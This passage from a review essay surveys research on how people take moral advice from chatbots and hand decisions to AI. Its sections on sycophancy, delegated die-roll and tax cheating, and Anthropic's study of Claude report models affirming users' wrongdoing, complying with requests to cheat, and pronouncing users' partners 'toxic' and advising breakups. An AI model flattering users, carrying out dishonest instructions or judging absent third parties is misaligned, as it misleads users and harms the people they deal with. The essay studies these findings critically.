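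Together, the experiments provide good evidence that a recommendation can shift moral judgements without a stated argument. *Justification optional* found this independently, with more people and a very different dilemma. The experiments provide much weaker evidence that arguments add nothing. We also don't know how long the changes last. Landes and colleagues suspect they may fade quickly, because people who haven't thought a question through have little reason to stick to the new answer.

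### When the advisor shares the user's values

Reasons may also affect which advisor people want to consult. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, gave 121 people in the US and Britain a questionnaire about their values and then showed them eight everyday dilemmas. In one, the user must choose between a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a work presentation.

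Three chatbots replied to each dilemma. For a participant who valued caring for others above achievement, one bot recommended the party because being there would show care for the friend. Another also recommended the party, but because turning up would strengthen the participant's reputation. The last bot recommended staying at home, and argued that caring for a friend includes not overextending oneself. Participants said which of the three they would ask if they faced a similar decision:

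| The bot's recommendation | The bot's reasons | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Fits the participant's values | Fit the participant's values | 31% |
| Fits the participant's values | Appeal to the competing value | 29% |
| Goes against the option those values favour | Fit the participant's values | 40% |

Park and colleagues suggest that people like to hear an alternative as long as it appeals to what they care about. If so, people don't always want a chatbot to agree with them. But the researchers used a questionnaire to infer which option each person's values favoured, and did not ask what the person would do. Someone who cares a lot about her friends may still want to stay at home, so a chatbot that recommended staying at home may have told her what she hoped to hear.

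The clearest comparison is between the two bots that recommended the party, because only their reasons differed. People chose them about equally often. This fits the earlier finding that reasons make little difference when the recommendation stays the same, though a small effect could again have gone undetected.

Participants were more willing to take a bot's advice than to let it act for them. The researchers described new tasks, such as answering an apology or screening job candidates, and let participants choose one of the bots or none. They chose none 12% of the time when the bot would only advise them, and 38% of the time when it would act for them in the same situations. When the bot would draft replies to friends who wanted advice, they chose none 27% of the time. Participants had preferred the bot that argued for the opposite option, but this preference disappeared when they chose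 a bot for these tasks, for which they hadn't seen its answers.

Participants with stronger priorities among their values were more likely to refuse a bot's advice or drafts. This result was exploratory and came from a small sample, and all the tasks were hypothetical. People with less settled priorities may consult a chatbot most readily.

### Advice that takes the user's side

The daughter would be asking about her own life, and she may hint to the chatbot what she wants to hear. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of situation in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*. They found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, including when the user described deception or illegal behaviour. In three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people, even a single conversation with a sycophantic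 model made participants less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict.

The detailed figures here come from an earlier version by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), which covers two experiments with 1,604 people. To measure sycophancy, the researchers used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts where the top-voted commenter said the writer had. On average, the models answered that the writer was not at fault in 51% of these cases. Reddit users are not moral authorities, but a model that sides with the writer in half of these cases is a poor source of a second opinion.

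In one experiment, 804 people imagined being the writer of such a post and read a chatbot's reply saying that they were either in the right or in the wrong. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own past with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's behaviour as either justified or unjustified. Participants then answered on scales of about seven points. This table gives the difference that the agreeing chatbot made, compared with the disagreeing one:

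| Participants' answers | Imagined conflict | Their own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Trust in the AI's moral character | +0.61 | +0.45 |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +0.47 | +0.43 |
| Willingness to use the AI again | +0.83 | +0.61 |

The effects on people's judgements were at most about half as large when the conflict was their own. They knew the other person and had presumably thought about the quarrel before. Still, a one-point change on a seven-point scale is substantial after one short conversation. A friendly, casual style made no difference to how people judged the imagined conflict, but slightly affected how they saw the AI. The researchers found no kind of person who was clearly less susceptible.

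These two experiments had no neutral chatbot. In the conversations about real conflicts, the comparison model had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The difference of about one point could mean that agreement made people more certain, that criticism made them less certain, or both.

It's also uncertain whether the agreeing chatbot made people's judgements worse. In the imagined conflicts, the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong, so greater confidence was probably a mistake. For the real conflicts, the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous situations and heard only the participant's side, so some people may have been right not to apologise. The researchers also measured what participants intended to do, not whether they later apologised.

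The agreeing chatbot mentioned the other person less often and was less likely to consider their point of view. This is a plausible explanation for the results, since a person who has just spent eight rounds discussing her own feelings may find it harder to see why her sister is upset. But the analysis was exploratory, and establishing the cause would require testing a chatbot that agrees with the user but also describes the other side.

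Participants did not seem to notice the flattery. Some described the agreeing chatbot as objective, fair or unbiased, and people whose chatbot had disagreed with them said the same of theirs about as often. So the daughter might well mistake a sycophantic reply for an impartial second opinion.

People may welcome an unexpected recommendation more readily than an accusation, which could explain why this result seems to conflict with Park's finding that people preferred a bot that argued for the opposite option. Park's participants were considering what to do in an imaginary dilemma, and none of the bots blamed them. Cheng's participants had already acted, or imagined that they had, and the disagreeing chatbot told them they were in the wrong.

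People who only check whether a recommendation seems good enough are also more likely to accept one that agrees with them. Someone who reads that she behaved reasonably has little reason to look for mistakes. Users rated the agreeing chatbot's replies as better, so developers who train models on such ratings may be teaching the models to agree more. Cheng and colleagues tested models available between March and August 2025, so their figures for how often models side with users may not describe current models.

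### Following wrong answers on factual tasks

Researchers can count people's mistakes on puzzles, which they can't do in the experiments on moral advice. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny instead of using one's own intuition or deliberation. They ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

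In three experiments, participants could consult an AI that was sometimes wrong. In one, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones (Podslice, *The Psychology of People*). Across all three, they accepted wrong answers 73.2% of the time and overruled them 19.7% of the time (Ars Technica, quoted in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*).

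These rates measure something different from the shifts on moral questions, which look much smaller. The puzzle figures count everyone who gave the AI's answer, including anyone who would have made the same mistake alone. The slider figures measure how far the average judgement moved, including the judgements of people who already agreed with the advice. People also already have views about promises and family when they consider the laptop dilemma, whereas few are attached to their first guess at a puzzle.

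The kind of person who follows the AI may also depend on the type of question. Shaw and Nave found that people were more likely to surrender to AI if they trusted it more, enjoyed effortful thinking less or scored lower on fluid intelligence. In the decisions Ikeda studied, fear of being wrong predicted the AI's influence, while trust in AI was unrelated to it. In Study 2, even participants with good reason to distrust AdviceAI shifted their judgements toward its advice. Lowering people's trust in chatbots might therefore protect them better on puzzles than on questions like the daughter's.

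## Experiments on handing moral decisions to machines

The daughter delegates her decision only if she lets the system choose for her, or lets it act, for instance by accepting a place at the care home on her behalf. Asking a machine for advice is a smaller step. In *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025), participants read 30 situations, such as wanting revenge on someone, and chose whether to seek guidance from an AI, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest. Anyone who picked the AI would still have been free to ignore its advice. People seem warier of delegating, as Park's participants were when a bot would act for them instead of advising them.

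The daughter might delegate because she thinks the system would judge better than she would. She might also find the decision painful and want it over with, much as Krügel's group suggested that people accept advice to escape a dilemma. Or she might want to avoid being blamed by her brother or blaming herself.

Of the three motives for delegating, only the belief that the system judges better follows directly from convincing ethical behaviour. The other two don't require trust in the system, although a system that sounds wise may give people who want to avoid blame a better excuse. Researchers can't distinguish these motives just by counting how many people delegate.

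### Aversion to machines that decide

The best-known experiments found that people don't want machines making moral decisions at all. Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, ran nine studies with people in the US and Canada. Most participants read about either a human or a machine making a life-changing decision. They then rated how far they agreed with statements such as that it was appropriate for this decision-maker to decide. Averages ran from 1 (least acceptable) to 5:

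| Decision | Human decides | Machine decides |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Whether to grant parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |
| A drone strike that kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |

In the drone study and the study where the child dies, participants read that the machine was "totally lacking in emotional compassion" and that the human had plenty. The researchers repeated the drone study without those descriptions, which could have produced the gap by themselves, and found nearly the same result. People also objected to the machine when its decision turned out well, so they weren't just reacting to bad outcomes. The gap was partly associated with participants' belief that machines are less able to think and feel.

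Bigman and Gray then tried to reduce the aversion. When they asked 100 people who should decide about the child's surgery, 4 chose the computer, 32 chose the doctor, and 64 chose the doctor after hearing the computer's recommendation. Most people accepted the machine's input as long as a human made the final decision.

Evidence that the machine was better greatly increased support for it, but only when people could compare it directly with the doctor. When both had a 75% success rate, 7% of participants chose the machine, compared with 72% when the machine's rate was 95% and the doctor's was 75%. When other participants rated just one decision-maker, they did not find a machine with a 95% success rate significantly more acceptable than one with a 75% rate.

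The jump from 7% to 72% shows that people will delegate a moral decision if they think the machine is better at it. Participants had no decision of their own to escape and nobody to blame them, so the other two motives can hardly explain the jump. However, the researchers told them the success rates. A chatbot user rarely has such a figure and may have to judge the chatbot by how it talks.

In one of the studies, participants heard the computer speak either in an expressionless voice, describing itself as having no emotions, or in an expressive voice, describing itself as able to feel. The expressive version was not significantly more acceptable (2.43 against 2.29). This is weak evidence about ethical-sounding chatbots, because participants barely believed that the expressive computer could feel (they rated its capacity for feeling at 1.95 out of 5), and because claiming to have emotions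 is different from reasoning well about a child's interests. Bigman and Gray suggest that some listeners may also have found the expressive computer unnerving, which could have cancelled out any benefit.

### Enforcing rules and dividing money

Later research suggests that the aversion depends on what the machine has to do. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, distinguish deciding what is right from enforcing rules that someone else has set, such as a ban on forced labour among a company's suppliers. In four of their five studies, participants read that a company had put either an AI or a human in charge of enforcing its ethical standards. They were somewhat more willing to buy from the company when it used an AI. For athletic shoes, average willingness to buy was 4.88 with the AI and 4.53 with the human, on a seven-point scale.

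A study about a bank suggests a reason. Participants suspected the AI of fewer ulterior motives than the human (3.02 against 4.36 out of 7). The scenarios encouraged suspicion of the human enforcer, who could gain from ignoring violations because the company tied executive pay to profits. A person could prefer the AI here simply because it has no bonus to protect, without thinking that it understands why forced labour is wrong.

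In the last study, 302 people rated whether a human or an AI would lead to more ethical outcomes, on a scale from 0 (the human) to 100 (the AI). The average was 46.9 when the job was to enforce existing rules and 34.5 when it was to work out what the rules should be. So people preferred a human to decide the rules, but a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that 46.9 is too close to 50 to show a preference about who enforces them. These participants were also judging a company's arrangements as customers, and none of them handed over a decision of their own.

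In *Ruled by robots*, Chugunova and Luhan (2024) studied whether people prefer a human or an algorithm to redistribute money, which is a moral decision because it depends on what counts as fair. The working-paper version reports that over 60% of participants in a laboratory experiment preferred the algorithm. The researchers found that this preference was not driven by an expectation that a human would be biased.

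Participants here were choosing who would decide about them, so their choice did not spare them a decision or blame for the outcome. This makes their preference more relevant to trust than a count of delegated decisions, but their trust may have been quite limited in scope. According to a summary by the Max Planck Institute for Innovation & Competition (2022), participants accepted any division that followed some principle of fairness, even one they did not share, and reacted very badly to divisions that followed none. They seem to have wanted a principled rule, which an algorithm can apply without sounding wise.

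The two sets of results are compatible. Dividing money is less serious than deciding whether a child should have dangerous surgery, and it is easier to imagine a formula for it. The daughter might reasonably let software check the care home's bills against its contract and still refuse to let it decide whether her father should live there.

### Cheating through a machine

People may also delegate because they want something done that they would be ashamed to do themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025). Ten times, participants saw the result of a die roll and reported it, earning one cent for reporting a one, two cents for a two, and so on up to six. An honest person would earn 35 cents on average, and someone who always reported a six would earn 60.

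Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and others instructed a machine to report for them. The researchers varied the form of the instructions. One group had to specify what the machine should report for each possible roll. Another group chose one of three sets of example data to train it on, and a third group turned a dial to a point between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

| How participants reported | Honest participants (approximate) |
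|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each roll | 75% |
| Chose data to train the machine | 50% |
| Set the dial | 15% |

People were more likely to ask a machine to lie when they could ask less explicitly. Köbis and colleagues think that vague instructions make cheating feel less wrong. Someone who tells a machine to report a six whenever the die shows a one knows that she is ordering a lie, but if she only turns a dial towards profit, she can tell herself that the machine decided how to make it.

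This interpretation is plausible, but the experiments did not directly confirm it. The researchers asked participants about their moral emotions and found no clear pattern. People may instead have taken the dial as permission, since the researchers had put "maximize profit" on it. A second experiment also complicates the idea that people delegate to avoid guilt. Participants could choose whether to delegate, and the researchers expected more of them to do so when the instructions were vague. About half delegated whichever form the instructions took, although the vague forms did change what people asked for.

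The researchers next let 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents. Participants reported that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, and they did not ask machines to cheat significantly more often than they asked humans. When participants asked for as much cheating as possible, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time. Most human agents refused, even though they would have earned more by complying.

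Another experiment used taxes instead of dice. Participants earned money by sorting numbers, then had to declare their income and pay 35% of it to the Red Cross. They told machines to declare slightly less of their income than they told human agents to (82.9% against 85.0%). Machines complied with about 60% of the requests for full cheating. Across the dice and tax experiments, human agents complied with about 25% to 40% of such requests.

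Köbis and colleagues also tested whether a written warning would stop the models from cheating. A general reminder that dishonesty is unfair helped less than a specific prohibition: "You are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances." The prohibition worked best when the researchers added it to the user's own instructions rather than to the developer's background instructions. Developers who relied on such prohibitions would have to write a separate rule for every kind of cheating. All four models have since been replaced, so the compliance rates may be out of date.

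These results don't show that people trusted the machine's ethics, because the cheaters already knew what they wanted and an agent with good moral judgement would have refused to do it. In a supplementary study, participants chose an agent after seeing how it had reported earlier rolls. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. A system that sounded conscientious might appeal less to people who want to cheat, so convincing ethical behaviour could reduce delegation among people with dishonest aims while increasing it among those who want a good decision.

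After trying the task both themselves and through agents, 74% of participants said they would rather do it themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated.

### Trust in an agent's plans

Someone who delegates in good faith can still check the system's plan. If a woman uses an agent to help arrange a care home for her father, it might first list its steps, such as asking for a room, sending his medical details and paying a deposit. If she can spot a bad plan, delegating is much less risky.

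He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, tested how well people oversee an AI assistant on everyday tasks without moral content. The assistant, based on the older OpenAI model GPT-3.5-turbo, wrote a plan for each of six tasks and then carried it out in a simulation. The researchers chose three tasks with sound plans and three with flawed ones. Depending on their group, the 248 participants could edit the plan, supervise the steps, do both or do neither.

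The table covers the 63 people who could do neither. The middle column follows from the published figures and gives the share who trusted that carrying out the plan could produce a correct result:

| Task | Quality of plan (out of 5) | Trusted the plan | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2 | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3 | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | 3 | 90% | 44% |
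| Change an alarm | 5 | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | 5 | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

Trust hardly varied with the quality of the plan, averaging 86% for the flawed plans and 87% for the sound ones. The clearest example is the currency task, where nearly nine in ten people trusted a plan that always caused the assistant to miss one of the two transactions the user wanted. The plan put both transactions into one step, but the assistant could perform only one action per step.

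The other plans are weaker evidence of overtrust. The plan for the credit card bill usually worked, so people who trusted it were usually right. The plan for the trip to Japan was sound, but the assistant then tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request, which people could not have foreseen by reading the plan.

Giving people more control did not make their trust more accurate. Letting people edit the currency plan raised the success rate from zero to only 10–13%, and people who edited sound plans sometimes made them worse. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)." Supervising the steps helped more on the trip to Japan, raising the success rate from about 5% to just over 20%.

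He and colleagues suggest that the plans misled people because they were clear, well organised and covered most of what the user had asked for, but they did not test this by comparing tidy plans with messy ones. The researchers also decided how much control each person had, so the study can't show why anyone would choose to delegate. It does suggest that the daughter might approve a flawed plan for her father's move because it looked orderly. People may find it even harder to judge whether an agent's choices are moral than to notice a missing transaction, especially since a model's stated views don't reliably predict how it acts.

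### The missing experiment

None of these experiments varies how ethical a system sounds while keeping its reliability the same, and then measures whether people hand it a decision that matters. Bigman and Gray's study of the expressive computer comes closest, but its participants only rated an imaginary machine and did not hand over a real decision.

A direct test could use real donations. Each participant would either divide $100 between a hospice and a food bank or let an AI system divide it. Beforehand, everyone would see the system answer the same ten moral questions, chosen because almost everyone agrees on the answers. For one group, the system would explain each answer in careful moral prose, and for the other it would give only the verdict. It would get the same eight questions right for both groups, so if more people delegated after reading the explanations, the system's record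 could not explain the difference.

To help separate the motives, researchers could give some participants the additional option of tossing a coin and tell some that the charities would find out who had made the decision.

| Main motive | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Thinking the system judges better | More people delegate to the system that explains itself, and few choose the coin |
| Avoiding the effort or distress of deciding | Many people delegate to either system, or toss the coin |
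| Avoiding blame | More people delegate when the charities will find out who decided |

The researchers would need to compare the two systems mainly among participants whose choice stays private. A participant who knows the charities will find out which system she chose might pick the one with the careful prose only because that choice would be easier to defend. Even in private, she might want an excuse for her own conscience, so the researchers should also ask participants to predict which system would divide the money better. If the careful prose increased delegation without changing those predictions, participants would probably be using it as an excuse.

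Such an experiment would not need to be very large. If 30% of people delegated to the system that gave only verdicts and 45% to the one that explained itself, about 160 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Making the decision important enough would be harder, because dividing $100 between two good causes matters far less than choosing where a parent should live.

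## What surveys and conversation records show about real use

People ask chatbots every day about decisions that matter to them, such as whether a parent should move into a care home. Experimenters cannot create these situations, but conversation records document them. The records can also cover years, whereas most of the experiments on advice and delegation covered a single sitting.

Conversation records are good evidence of what people ask for, but they leave out most of what happens next. Suppose the daughter types "Should I move my father into a care home?", reads the reply and closes the window. She may follow the recommendation, or talk to her brother and do the opposite. She may have made up her mind weeks ago and only wanted to see whether the chatbot would object. The transcript would look the same in every case.

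Conversation records also lack a comparison group. If frequent users ask for more verdicts, using chatbots may have made them less inclined to decide for themselves, or they may always have been that way. Surveys can describe a whole population, including people who never use chatbots, but they depend on what people remember and are willing to admit.

### Asking for a verdict or for considerations

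Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, tried to measure how common oracle use is, that is, how often people ask a model to settle a personal question for them. (Myra Cheng also led the *Science* study of sycophancy.) They divided personal questions into four tasks and gave each task a pair of roles that a user can assign to the model. Here are the pairs, with questions the daughter might ask:

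| Task | Oracle role | Alternative role |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding people | Interpreter: "Is he refusing because he's afraid?" | Contextualizer: "What might make an old man refuse?" |
| Judging | Evaluator: "Would it be wrong to move him against his wishes?" | Deliberator: "What should I consider before moving him against his wishes?" |
| Choosing what to do | Decision-maker: "Should I accept the place?" | Strategist: "What are the alternatives to a care home?" |
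| Writing | Ghost-writer: "Write to my brother and tell him I've decided." | Editor: "Here's my letter to my brother. Make it kinder." |

The Evaluator and Deliberator roles are the closest to morality. Someone who wants an Evaluator asks for a verdict, which she might accept on the model's word, while someone who wants a Deliberator asks for considerations and reaches her own verdict. But the Evaluator role also includes predictions and other non-moral assessments, and the study gives no separate count of moral questions.

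An LLM sorted the messages into the eight roles or a ninth category for everything else. It agreed with each of two human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. The researchers counted only explicit requests, so describing a quarrel at length without asking anything did not count as treating the model as an oracle.

They first applied this method to two public datasets. WildChat contains conversations with ChatGPT from February 2023 to May 2024, and ThoughtTrace contains conversations that 1,058 people had with newer models in 2026. After some filtering, 18% of the WildChat messages and 38% of the ThoughtTrace messages were personal questions that fitted one of the eight roles. This table gives the share of those questions that treated the model as an oracle:

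| Type of question | WildChat | ThoughtTrace |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding people, or judging | over 90% | over 90% |
| Choosing what to do | 44% | 45% |
| Writing | 56% | 52% |

The figure of over 90% may reflect how people ordinarily phrase questions in English as much as it reflects deference. People ask their friends "Am I being unreasonable?", and the friend usually gives reasons along with an answer. Hardly anyone asks a friend what perspectives different people might have. When the question is about choices, the alternative wording comes naturally ("What are my options?"), and the split is close to even.

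A request for a verdict can also get a reply full of considerations, as the daughter's did, and she might weigh them carefully and reject the recommendation. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their method captures how people pose questions, not what they do with the answers, and they take no position on which questions it is reasonable to hand over. The 90% is therefore a rough upper limit on how often people who ask such questions in these datasets explicitly request a verdict and then defer to it, and the true figure could be far lower.

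### Changes over time

The trends in the older public data are weak. In WildChat, Interpreter and Evaluator questions both rose as a share of personal questions, but each rise was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). As a share of all messages, only Interpreter questions rose significantly. The dataset also ends in May 2024 and contains too many heavy users to represent the public.

Cheng and colleagues wanted newer and more private data, so they built a website where people could upload their whole ChatGPT or Claude history. The site analysed the messages and passed on only the labels, so the researchers never received the conversations. Fifty-two Americans donated 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026. The share of oracle messages rose steadily across successive three-month periods (r = 0.80). Requests to interpret people and to make decisions rose most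 clearly, while requests for a range of options fell.

A correlation of 0.80 means that the share closely followed an upward line, but it doesn't measure how steep that line was. The donors were also an unusual group. Of the 932 people who started the first questionnaire, 139 qualified because they regularly used a chatbot for personal matters and had had more than 50 conversations with one. Only 52 of those finished. People with embarrassing histories may have dropped out, or people worried about their own use may have been keener to take part, so it's hard to say which way the selection biases the result.

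Even for these 52 people, the rise could have several causes. The models improved a lot between 2022 and 2026, so asking them for more advice would be reasonable. Donors may also have started using chatbots at different times, so the messages from each period would come from a different mix of people. The researchers say they can't fully separate changes in users' behaviour from changes in the models or in who was using them.

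### What users think they are doing

Before uploading their histories, the donors said which roles they used chatbots for and ranked them by frequency. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent role. With eight roles to choose from, random guessing would have produced six or seven correct answers.

Donors mostly erred by describing themselves as more independent than their records showed. As a group, they ranked Deliberator second among their uses and Decision-maker fourth, but in their records Decision-maker came first and Deliberator second to last. This suggests that people ask for verdicts more often than they realise, much as readers of ChatGPT's trolley advice underestimated its influence on them.

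Part of the gap may arise because users remember the whole exchange, whereas the researchers classified only the users' questions. Someone who asks "Was I unfair to my manager?" and gets three paragraphs of considerations may honestly remember discussing those considerations. The researchers could test this by classifying the replies as well and checking whether people's descriptions of their own use match the replies better than the questions.

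After seeing their results, 35 of the 52 said they were surprised. Twenty-three said they used AI more than they would like, 25 said they used it about the right amount, and four wanted to use it more. When asked what they would change, 19 said they intended to rely on it less as an oracle. The researchers did not check whether they did.

The donors' comments suggest why they ask for verdicts. One said, "I get decision overwhelm and want something else to take care of that". Another said they asked AI to decide when they were stressed and went back to working things out alone when life calmed down. A third blamed self-doubt. People could have any of these reasons without thinking the model is especially wise. These are only a few comments, but they fit the suggestion by Krügel's group that people take advice as a way out of a hard choice.

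### Two experiments on why people ask for verdicts

Cheng and colleagues also tested whether the advisor's identity matters. In a preregistered experiment, 520 people each discussed a real relationship or work decision they were unsure about. Some talked to an AI. Others believed they were talking to another participant, but that participant was an LLM, with delays added to make it more convincing.

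Oracle requests made up 20.0% of messages to the AI and 11.1% of messages to the supposed human. Most people in both groups made at least one (65.4% and 51.2%). So people seem to ask an AI for verdicts more readily than they ask a stranger. About two thirds of the gap came from requests to make a decision, which the researchers attribute to the topics they offered. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence on whether people bring more moral questions to a machine.

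The difference may also come from something other than people's beliefs about AI. The LLM playing a human presumably wrote differently from the ordinary chatbots, and people may be less likely to ask a hesitant, chatty partner for a decision. They may also think it rude to ask a stranger to settle their problems, or doubt that a stranger would do it well. If the daughter didn't ask a chatbot, she would more realistically turn to her brother or a priest than to a stranger, and she might ask either of them for a verdict just as readily.

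Participants in that group had described AI with a metaphor before talking to the AI. Each additional standard deviation of warmth in the metaphor was associated with about 55% higher odds of making an oracle request. This fits the Malaysian survey in which people who found chatbots more likeable also rated them as more moral, but it is again only a correlation.

The other experiment varied how the chatbot behaved. Ibrahim and co-authors had earlier run a three-week study in which 1,015 people talked regularly to a chatbot that flattered them, one that challenged them, or a balanced one that did neither. The researchers assigned the chatbots at random, so differences between the groups are good evidence about the effect of the chatbot's behaviour. Cheng and colleagues went back to the messages and counted oracle requests:

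| Chatbot | Oracle messages | Change over three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 5.4% | Significant rise (r = 0.62) |
| Challenging | 5.5% | Rise just short of significance (r = 0.55) |
| Balanced | 4.4% | No significant rise (r = 0.40) |

The challenging chatbot had the same effect, so flattery can't be the whole explanation. Both chatbots took a side. Users increasingly asked the flattering one to interpret themselves and others, and the challenging one to evaluate. Users may learn to ask a chatbot for verdicts if it tends to give them.

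The effect was small. Participants sent an average of 94 messages each, so a rise from 4.4% to 5.4% is about one extra oracle message per person in three weeks. The trends over time also differ less than they appear to in the table. Judging by the published p-values, each correlation is based on about twelve data points, so correlations of 0.62 and 0.40 could easily come from the same underlying trend. Still, if a chatbot's manner affects how people use it, developers have some control over oracle use, and the same researchers later tested ways of making models' replies less oracle-like.

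### A million and a half conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed a much larger set of records, about 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, over one week in December 2025. The researchers, from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the research group ACS, used software that summarises groups of similar conversations, so that nobody had to read an individual user's messages.

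The researchers looked for conversations that could weaken a person's control over her own life in one of three ways. She might come to believe something false (reality distortion), make value judgements that are not really her own (value judgement distortion), or act against her values (action distortion). Since a transcript rarely reveals a person's real values, they mostly measured whether the conversation was of a kind that could lead to distortion.

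A value judgement conversation counted as mild if the user occasionally asked for Claude's opinion about values, and as moderate if she regularly treated it as an arbiter of right and wrong. It counted as severe if she handed over her moral judgement systematically, for example by writing "I only trust your ethical guidance". The researchers also recorded authority projection, in which the user treats the AI as an authority above herself. Anthropic's own summary gives these approximate rates:

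| Share of conversations | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Authority projection | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

The rates for value judgements add up to about one conversation in 50. That average includes programming conversations, which made up about 40% of use and hardly ever raised the problem. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three kinds of distortion.

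Sharma and colleagues measure people against their own values, so they don't have to decide which moral answers are correct. But this means they aren't measuring overtrust. Tom's vegetarianism would worry them because it came from Ruth and not from him, even if Ruth is always right. They accept that deference can be harmless, and compare Claude's position to that of a doctor, whose authority puts patients at risk without necessarily harming them.

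The severe figures are less certain than the sample size suggests. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the conversations on a four-level scale, and over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a generous standard with so few levels. Moderate cases were ten times as common as severe ones, so if the model wrongly rated one moderate conversation in 20 as severe, those errors would be half of the severe total. The researchers warn against treating their rates as precise.

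### Claude as moral arbiter

In one large group of the summarized conversations, users asked about their romantic relationships, often over dozens of exchanges, with questions such as "am I wrong" and "did I handle it correctly". Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them. The users seemed to accept these verdicts without adding any reasoning of their own, and some ended relationships based on them.

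Claude most often took over a value judgement by judging another person's character, for example by calling a user's partner "manipulative". This is one of the questions on which a chatbot is least reliable, because it has only the user's account. If the daughter complains about her brother for an hour and then asks who is being selfish, the model's only information about him comes from her complaints.

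Users asked for these judgements in nearly every case and rarely objected to them. Anthropic concludes that people were voluntarily giving up their own judgement and Claude was going along. This seems right about who started the exchange, but the three-week experiment suggests that the chatbot's earlier answers can affect what people ask for later.

The authority projection category covered several kinds of conversation. Users most often treated Claude as an expert or mentor, but some addressed it as "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. Some of these conversations were role play. In others, users demanded that Claude call *them* master, and the classifier flagged those by mistake. The rate of one in 3,900 may therefore be a poor measure of how many people sincerely regard Claude as a moral authority. It would also leave out users who do so without saying it.

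In the main sample, the researchers found no clear case of a user adopting a value judgement that wasn't her own. They point out that their method could detect this only if she recognised it and told Claude in the same conversation. Someone who has adopted Claude's opinion of her brother will usually think it is her own. They did find signs of the other two kinds of distortion. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted, then returned to express regret, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

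### Approval ratings and trends

Sharma and colleagues applied the same method to over 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that Claude's users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. In all three categories, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average. Similarly, people in the experiments on flattery gave better ratings to the chatbot that agreed with them.

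Approval fell below average when users showed signs of having made a judgement or taken an action that went against their values. This suggests that people regret deferring once they live with the results, but the evidence is partly circular because the classifier used expressions of regret as one of those signs, and people who have just expressed regret seldom give a thumbs up. Users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs kept giving high ratings, presumably because they still held the beliefs.

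The researchers tested whether training rewards conversations that take judgement away from people. They ran a preference model, which scores possible replies during training, on 360 invented conversations in which the user invites the AI to take over. Choosing the replies it scored highest did not much change how often the AI took over, so the scoring neither strongly encouraged this nor reliably discouraged it.

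The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. Anthropic had released new models shortly before, but the rise continued for months, so the release can't fully explain it. People who rate conversations are also not typical users. As models make fewer simple mistakes, users have less reason to complain about them, so personal conversations will make up more of the ratings even if nothing else changes.

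Anthropic was studying its own product, so it has an interest in finding that harm is rare, and outsiders can't check the conversations. One of its models also rated the behaviour of others from the same family, and may have overlooked faults they share. But the company published some unflattering findings, and the researchers released the classifier's instructions so that others could repeat the analysis on other chatbots. So far, the rates apply only to Claude in one week of 2025.

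### Who turns to a chatbot for moral advice

Neither study of conversations reveals much about who the users are or what they believe. To investigate this, Zheng, Law and colleagues surveyed two samples of Americans, 695 people in all, for *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*. They asked how often participants sought moral advice from an AI chatbot, on a scale from "never" to "once a day or more".

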